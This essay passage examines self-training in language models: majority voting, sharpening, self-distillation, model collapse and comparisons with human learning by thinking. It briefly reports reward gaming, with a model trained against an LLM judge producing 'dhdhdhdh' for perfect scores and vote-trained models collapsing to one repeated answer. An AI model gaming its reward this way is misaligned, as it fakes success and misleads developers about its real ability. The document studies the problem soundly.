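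Current reasoning models are much better at this. They often stop mid-solution, write something like "Wait", and fix a mistake that nobody has pointed out. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that they correct themselves this way far more often than ordinary language models. They can do this without a verifier, but they generally needed one to become good at it, and many developed the habit during training in which an answer key or a program marked their answers.

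### Letting the model vote

Developers can also have a model answer each question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This helps identify the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from 25 independent attempts is then right about 85% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right about 15% of the time.

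Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on each of 70 questions and 40% of the time on each of another 30, so its overall accuracy is 54%. If it learns to give the majority answer, its overall accuracy rises to about 64%. If it repeats the process until it always gives the answer it originally gave most often, its overall accuracy reaches 70%, but its accuracy on the other 30 questions falls from 40% to zero.

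Voting works better when there are many possible answers, because the wrong ones tend to differ from each other. An answer that the model gives 40% of the time will usually win if the rest of its attempts are spread over ten different mistakes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the majority answer was more accurate than a single attempt on three of its test sets. When that is true, the model can learn by using the vote as a verifier.

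*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of training as sharpening, which means shifting a model towards the answers to which it already gives the highest probability. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, one simple way to sharpen them is to square each probability and rescale them to add up to 100%. This gives 66%, 24% and 11%, and doing it again gives 87%, 11% and 2%. Sharpening helps if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, the probability of the right answer falls from 30% to 11% after two rounds.

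The idea is that models have "hidden knowledge". A model may give a good answer a higher probability than a poor one, but rarely write it because there are so many possible answers. Training the model on the answers it scores highest makes it more likely to write them. This is a computational version of what Lombrozo calls accessibility, and also resembles what happened to Tesser's participants, who became more certain of an opinion they already held.

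In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, on reasoning that led to the answers it gave most often, without using an answer key. Its accuracy on school word problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Later researchers used agreement with the most common answer as a reward in reinforcement learning, and some got gains close to those from training with an answer key.

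Not all of those gains came from the votes being right. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that many of these studies used, with several kinds of reward. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 29 percentage points with rewards based on an answer key, 27 with rewards based on majority votes, and 21 with random rewards. Other families of models often gained nothing from random rewards. For Qwen, much of the training seems to have brought out a way of solving problems that the model already had, regardless of what was rewarded.

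Training on votes also tends to go wrong if it continues for too long. The model is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its own answers, and the easiest way to achieve that is to give the same answer every time, so a model that answered "7" to every question would get full marks. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which compares methods that use a model's own signals as the reward, reports early success followed by collapse. It finds that such training strengthens the model's initial preferences, that different methods fail in different ways, and that keeping the dataset small prevents the collapse. Even wrong majority votes could improve a model's reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning behind a wrong answer still contains many sound steps.

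### Training with no filter at all

Self-training can also be done without a vote. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on its own solutions. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and didn't run the programs or check whether they were correct.

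All six models tested improved. A version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights improved the most, solving 42.4% of problems in a programming test before training and 55.3% afterwards. On the hardest problems, its chance of finding a solution within five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by how a model chooses each word. It could not be explained by the model learning facts about programming from its own programs. At some points in a program, which they call locks, only one continuation is right, such as the value that has to follow "if n ==". The model usually ranks it first, but gives a little probability to many wrong alternatives. At other points, which they call forks, several continuations are reasonable, such as starting a function with a loop or with a call to itself.

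Small error rates at the locks compound quickly. If a program has 100 locks and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all of them right only 37% of the time. If it gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it gets all of them right 90% of the time. So a model can improve a lot by dropping its least likely words, even if no one knows which of its programs work.

Users can already make a model avoid unlikely words by lowering its temperature, which controls how much it varies its choices. But this also makes the model stick to a single approach at the forks. The researchers had the models write the programs they would train on at a raised temperature, usually limiting each choice to the most likely words. Training on these programs made the models more precise at the locks and left several options open at the forks. Changing only the temperature never raised the original 30-billion-weight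 model's score above 43.5%.

The researchers also trained the model on deliberately bad data. They set the temperature so high, with no limit on the choice of words, that about 62% of the model's answers contained no usable code, and many turned into nonsense in several languages. Training on these answers still raised its score to 48.1%, so correct programs can't have been the main source of the improvement.

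This is very close to a pure case of learning by thinking. The problems came from outside, but without solutions. The researchers searched for good settings using scores on the same programming test, which may have let in a little information. The model only became more reliable at writing programs it could already write some of the time, which is useful but quite different from working out something new.

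Selecting examples may help less than expected. In *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on questions without answers. The teacher copy of each model could also see related questions and the model's own earlier responses to them. The researchers kept the fifth of the questions on which this extra context changed the teacher's answer most, and accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points. But training on all the questions did slightly better for one model (67.1% compared with 66.7%) and nearly as well for another (62.7% compared with 63.1%).

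### Correct answers that teach a bad habit

Training can also fail when every answer is right. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a seven-billion-weight model write solutions to mathematics problems, either unaided or after reading a full correct solution. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 800 correct responses of each kind.

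| Model | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH500 (a broader set) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Trained on its unaided correct solutions | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Trained on correct solutions written with help | 20.2% | 65.5% |

The two sets of responses differed in how much doubt they expressed. On a sample of problems, the unaided model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times per response. When given the solution, it used them about 9 times per response, and its responses were a seventh as long. It had less need for such words because it already had the solution. A model trained on the shorter responses learns their confident style but doesn't have the solution that justified it, so it is less likely to stop and check when it makes a mistake.

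The self-distillation method used in recent work has the same weakness. When the teacher could see full solutions, the model's score on the competition problems fell by about 40%. It fell less when the teacher saw only a short final solution without the reasoning that led to it. In chemistry, however, the method quickly improved scores and shortened responses. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can do well without expressing doubt when it trains on a narrow range of problems, but needs to express it when it faces unfamiliar ones.

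These models had seen correct solutions, so they weren't learning from thought alone. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* describes a version without that help. Researchers told two models to reason without expressing any doubt, kept 800 of each model's correct responses, and trained the models on them. On the same 30 competition problems, one model's score fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and the other's from 16.7% to 3.3%. These drops are only two and four problems, so the experiment proves little by itself, but its result agrees with that of the larger experiment.

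A filter that checks only final answers would have passed every one of these responses. But how a model reaches a right answer also matters if it has to check its own work, because it relies on doubting and rechecking when a problem is hard, even if those steps seem unnecessary on an easy one.

### Losing variety

A model that trains on the answers it already favours can score better on average and still lose the ability to solve some problems. Suppose it solves one problem in 60% of its attempts and another in 20%, for an average of 40%. Given ten attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has an 89% chance of solving the second. If training raises its success rate on the first to 100% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

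Song and colleagues found that the effective variety of models' answers fell over repeated rounds of judging and training. Zhang's method seems to avoid this, at least in a single round, since the Qwen models' success rate within five attempts rose more than their success rate on a single attempt.

The loss is worst when each new model trains only on text from the one before. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the result model collapse. (Researchers who train models on majority votes also use the word "collapse", but they usually mean that the model has found a way to get rewards without solving problems.) Shumailov's group fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to write new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and so on. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with differently coloured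 tails.

Models trained on their own outputs lose rare things first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a language. A sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A model that only counts the words in that sample would then never use it, and neither would any model trained on that model's output. Neural networks also lose rare words, but more slowly, because they give some probability to words they haven't seen in a particular place.

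The range of common things shrinks too. Suppose a model learns the average and variance of heights in a population, then generates 100 heights for the next model to learn from, and each later model does the same. A sample varies slightly less around its own average than around the true one. If each model calculates variance as the average squared distance from its sample's own average, without the usual correction for sample size, each generation therefore loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 generations, only about 37% of the original variance is left.

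Keeping real data changes this a great deal. Shumailov's group found that the models deteriorated much less when 10% of the original articles stayed in the training text at every generation. In another paper from 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that developers have no need to throw old data away, and studied what happens when each generation's text is added to everything that came before. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they worked out the effect exactly. If new data replaces the old, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

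1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error. After ten generations, this is 1.55 times the original error instead of ten times, and it never exceeds about 1.64 however long the process continues. Each new batch is a smaller share of the whole collection, so its mistakes have less influence. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern, with the error growing when generated text replaced the original and staying under control when it was added.

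The original data can protect what the first model learned because it still contains details that later models have lost. It is an outside source, like a notebook that someone rereads before their memory of the events has changed too much. But it can't be used to tell whether a new conclusion is right unless it already contains the answer.

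## Whether the human case supports the expectation that models can improve themselves

Because people gain knowledge by thinking, it can seem natural to expect that language models will too, and that a model could keep improving by training on its own outputs. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues trained PaLM on its most common answers. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) appeals to the human case when introducing this method, contrasting models, which need large amounts of high-quality labelled data, with the human brain, which can refine its reasoning "without external inputs".

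Written out in full, this argument from precedent has four premises:

1. People can gain knowledge by thinking, with no new information from outside.
2. Language models can run processes that do the same job as human thinking.
3. Training can store the results of those processes in a model's weights.
4. Nothing relevant stops the gains from accumulating over many rounds.

So models can keep improving by training on their own outputs.

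### Possibility, design and forecast

The most modest conclusion is that a model can improve at all in this way, which requires only the first three premises. The human case helps by answering the objection that thinking can't add knowledge, since people plainly learn by thinking. But the second and third premises are about models, so no experiment on people can establish them. Experiments on models have established them, so the conclusion no longer depends on the human case. For instance, Zhang's coding models improved by training on programs that nobody had checked.

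Developers can also use human thinking as a guide to design, with mixed results so far. Active reading, which borrows study techniques from people, beat plain paraphrasing. But copying the way dreams combine unrelated memories improved the method that imitates sleep by less than one percentage point. *Human Simulation Computation* (Su, 2026) designs a whole system around human habits of thought, such as looking for differences, comparing candidates and reflecting on results, but supports it only with theoretical analysis.

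Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is wary of taking inspiration from brains. In remarks that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Karpathy points out that evolution produced brains, while models come from imitating text people put on the internet. He compares models to ghosts rather than animals, though he would like to make them somewhat more animal-like.

Psychology experiments may also be a poor guide because they use small, artificial tasks. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that the scale and richness of a learner's experience can change what it learns. In one example, agents that learned language in an interactive three-dimensional world handled new combinations of words perfectly, while agents that learned from images did much worse. A finding about eight robots might therefore not carry over to a model trained on a vast range of text. One commenter replied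 that people bring a lifetime of varied experience to the laboratory, so even a small task can reveal how a richly trained mind works.

This dispute doesn't matter very much for design, because developers can test a borrowed idea directly on a model, and a bad analogy leads only to a failed experiment. Research on models might also help people. Lombrozo asks whether prompts that work on language models could suggest ways to help people think.

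It is much bolder to predict from the human precedent that a model will keep improving round after round. That prediction depends on the fourth premise, which is the one there is the least human evidence about.

### One gain or many

Experiments on people measure single gains over short periods. Williams and Lombrozo's participants spent less than seven minutes on eight robots, Clement's mathematician thought about the spring for about half an hour, and the eighth-graders explained their text in about two hours. Studies of mental practice can last weeks, but they usually compare one skill before and after, and many of the athletes kept training in the meantime. Everyone in these experiments had spent their life in contact with the world and other people, and returned to that contact afterwards.

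None of these studies tested whether the gains continue in a person who can only think. A few historical cases come closer. The Russian army captured the French engineer Jean-Victor Poncelet in 1812 and held him at Saratov until 1814. Without mathematics books, he reconstructed what he had learned as a student, then developed ideas that became a foundation of projective geometry. His case shows that a well-trained person can make a lot of progress by thinking. But Poncelet had other prisoners for company, and he was working on mathematics, which requires unusually little from the outside world.

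A single gain is compatible with very different futures. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right, and one round of self-training raises this to 58%. Later rounds could go like this:

| What happens to the gains | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is half the one before | 58% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 65.5% |
| They stay the same | 58% | 66% | 74% | 82% | 90% |
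| Each is 4 points lower than the one before, because errors build up | 58% | 62% | 62% | 58% | 50% |

If the gains keep halving, the model never gets past 66%. An experiment that stops after the first round can't show whether this will happen. For models without an outside check, the evidence mostly suggests that gains shrink or reverse. Song and colleagues found that the benefit of having a model judge its own outputs disappeared after a few rounds, and training a model on the majority vote among its own answers tends to work at first and then collapse.

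Humanity as a whole is a better precedent than any individual. Nobody taught our species chemistry or calculus, yet human knowledge has accumulated for thousands of years, so perhaps a population of models could teach itself too. But people were making observations the whole time. They also had children, who had to learn everything afresh and sometimes questioned it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy gave his impression, which is not an experimental finding, that adults "collapse" over their lives and return to the same thoughts, while children still say things that shock people. A model training on its own text lacks the regular supply of new minds that human culture gets.

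### Four differences between people and models

Han and colleagues try to explain why learning by thinking so often fails in models. They attribute the failures to four differences between models and people, which they call structural asymmetries. Their theoretical paper reports no new experiments but makes testable predictions.

A model checks its work with the same weights that produced it, whereas people's monitoring of their thinking is at least partly separate from the thinking itself. If false information in the weights leads to a wrong answer, it will probably also affect the check. But the same weights can give different results in a different context, as they did once GPT-4 had written out its calculation.

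*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models can check themselves. Models attempted problems repeatedly, using different strategies, knowledge from earlier rounds and checks they generated themselves. Commercial models improved by 10.4 to 14.8 percentage points on the hardest problems in a programming test, with no external feedback and no change to their weights. So using the same weights to answer and to check doesn't rule out self-correction. Han and colleagues predict more cautiously that self-correction will help more the better a model's judgments separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

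A judge's blind spots matter more in long training runs. Karpathy told Patel about a model that trained on rewards from a language model acting as judge. The rewards suddenly became almost perfect, but the model's solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge happened to give full marks. He thinks such training may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. This can happen even if the judge is a second model with different weights.

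The difference between people and models most relevant to accumulation is that models can learn in a closed loop, which Han and colleagues argue people never do. What people know has already been checked against the world and other people, and will be checked again, whereas a model's outputs can become its only inputs. Models do benefit from earlier checks, since people had checked much of what is in the training text before writing it down, but a closed loop lacks the later ones. Developers can restore these by adding new data, running the model's programs or using a proof checker. That is sensible engineering, but the model is then no longer improving by thinking alone, so its progress doesn't support the original argument.

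Han and colleagues conclude that learning by thinking is reliable, in people and machines, only when it stays connected to outside signals. They cite methods such as STaR and Voyager, which succeeded with such signals, and attempts at self-correction that failed without them. But these methods also differ in many other ways. The experiment they propose would be more convincing, because it gives the same model the same number of revisions with and without an outside check. Their conclusion also seems too strong for a single step. Someone who works out that today is the day to avoid a certain car park doesn't need anyone to confirm it. The conclusion is more plausible for a long series of steps, because early mistakes affect everything that follows.

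Another difference is that models simulate in words and symbols, while people can draw on perception and movement. This is less true of AI systems that work with images and video, and it isn't clear how much physical experience would help a language model. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* reports little evidence from controlled experiments that such experience improves performance on tests of language alone. Han and colleagues suggest giving models pairs of problems with the same logical structure, one about physical objects and one in abstract symbols. They predict that models will do worse on the physical version and that extra attempts won't close the gap. If they are right, the gap would limit self-training for robots much more than for algebra.

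The remaining difference between people and models is how efficiently they search. Choosing the most common of 40 answers takes a model about 40 times as much computation as writing one, while people, who have little time and memory, have learned to concentrate on promising ideas. In the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4 succeeded 4% of the time with chain of thought and 74% when it searched through many partial solutions. The search took a lot of computation, but a model trained on the results can later use them with much less. The amount of computation needed affects how quickly a model can improve rather than whether it can. Models may even have an advantage here, since developers can buy more computing power but can't enlarge a person's working memory.

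### What models inherit from people

Models also start from text that records the products of human thinking, a difference that isn't among the four asymmetries. The text contains proofs, worked solutions, arguments and many examples of people noticing their own mistakes. This gives a model a head start but makes the comparison with people harder to interpret. A model might write "Actually, I made a mistake" because people write such things, whether or not it has found one. To show that the model's process does the same job as a person's, researchers have to check that it improves the answers.

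Some of what a person would have to work out is already in a language model's training text. A child can learn something by realising that a needle has an eye but can't see, while a model has probably read that riddle many times. A model that trains on ordinary human-like reflections may therefore be repeating what it has already read. But nobody has read more than a tiny part of what the largest models train on, so it may contain many useful connections that no person has made.

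A model can learn something about a process by training on its products. The small model that trained only on lists of Othello moves learned to keep track of the board, which the lists never showed. Su argues that models don't inherit human methods of thinking from text, because language is only a product of thinking, but that doesn't follow. Othello is an easy case, though, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas people leave many of their thoughts out of what they write.

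Models also inherit people's assumptions. Anthropic describes how Claude at first doubted a result it had found in 2026 about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training text that open problems are hard and that AI models have limitations. Claude arrived at the result after some encouraging prompts from people, and a model training alone might have kept its doubts and reinforced them.

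### Many attempts at once

Karpathy pointed out to Patel that a person rarely makes hundreds of separate attempts at the same problem. A person also can't forget the first attempt before starting the second. A model can make hundreds of attempts and start each one with no memory of the others. If it solves a hard problem in only 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in 300.

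The difficulty is recognising the right answer. On average, only 3 of those 300 attempts are right. A judge that accepts 90% of the right answers and only 1% of the wrong ones would pass about 2.7 right answers and 3.0 wrong ones, so fewer than half of the accepted answers would be right. Running many attempts helps most when a nearly perfect check is available.

The attempts may not be very independent either. Karpathy's example is ChatGPT, which seemed to know only about three jokes. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a similar problem with research ideas. Models that don't reason before answering produced a narrow range of ideas. Reasoning models explored more widely, but no model spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist, though scientists do so more freely.

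If Lombrozo is right that the role of learning by thinking in people and machines will diverge as machines escape human limits on memory and speed, we will learn least from human experiments about the most capable models, which are usually the ones that forecasts of self-improvement are about. Those models could still gain just as much from thinking. A model with a vast memory may be able to recall answers that a person would have to work out, but there will always be harder questions that it can't answer from memory.

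### Mathematics

Mathematics is the subject best suited to learning by thinking. Its conclusions follow from axioms, so a model doesn't need to observe anything, and a proof checker can pick out one valid proof from thousands of failed attempts.

A result from October 2026 shows how much a model can achieve. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each of which can be satisfied in three ways, such as "Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays away". The task is to find out whether any guest list satisfies all the conditions. With n possible guests, there are 2ⁿ possible lists. Computer scientists had found methods faster than trying every list, but many believed that the time required must still grow like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. They called this the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

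Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that shrinks relative to the number of variables, n, as n grows. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The paper's label lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

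This strongly supports the second premise of the argument from precedent, that models can run processes that do the same job as human thinking. It isn't evidence for or against the third or fourth, because finding a proof doesn't change the model's weights. To test whether gains accumulate, developers would have to train a model on its own proof, show that it could then solve new problems it couldn't solve before, and repeat this several times. A model that works without human input may also still get outside help from programs it runs or from a proof checker.

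Sustained improvement still seems more likely in mathematics than in most other subjects. A model can attempt proofs, train on the ones that pass a checker and then try harder problems, and the checker will reject a bad argument however persuasive it is. AlphaZero is a better precedent for this than any human experiment, because it kept improving over many rounds of play against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. Mathematics differs from a game in that someone also has to choose what is worth proving, since a checker would accept an endless supply of true but pointless theorems.

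### Questions that need an observation

The data processing inequality implies that a model can't settle a question about the world by training on its own text if what it knows leaves that question open. Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* contrasts a mathematical proof, which people can check against formal rules, with a prediction of what a protein does, which scientists can check only by making the protein and testing it in a living system.

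Thinking can still produce good hypotheses about such questions. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and in a later trial it helped some patients. He formed the hypothesis by combining published findings, but a trial was needed to find out whether the treatment worked.

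AI may be making ideas like this much easier to produce than to test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output. As Hall notes, the researchers recruited through online panels, so frequent users of AI may have been overrepresented. The survey also doesn't show that the untested hypotheses are bad. But a model trained on them as if they were established would learn the false ones along with the true ones.

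Asking another model to judge the hypotheses only partly solves this. Evans reports that 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and that automated judges agreed only weakly with their ratings. A fairly small model did better than the leading ones by up to 27% after training on those ratings, which gave it information from outside. Even the scientists' ratings are a doubtful standard because, unlike experimental results, they were biased towards ideas that resembled the scientists' own.

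Thinking can still reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a scientist has ten possible explanations, only one of which is right. Testing them one at a time could take nine experiments. If the scientist can think of experiments that each rule out about half of the remaining explanations, four are enough. One open question Lombrozo lists is how people and machines decide when to keep thinking and when to gather evidence.
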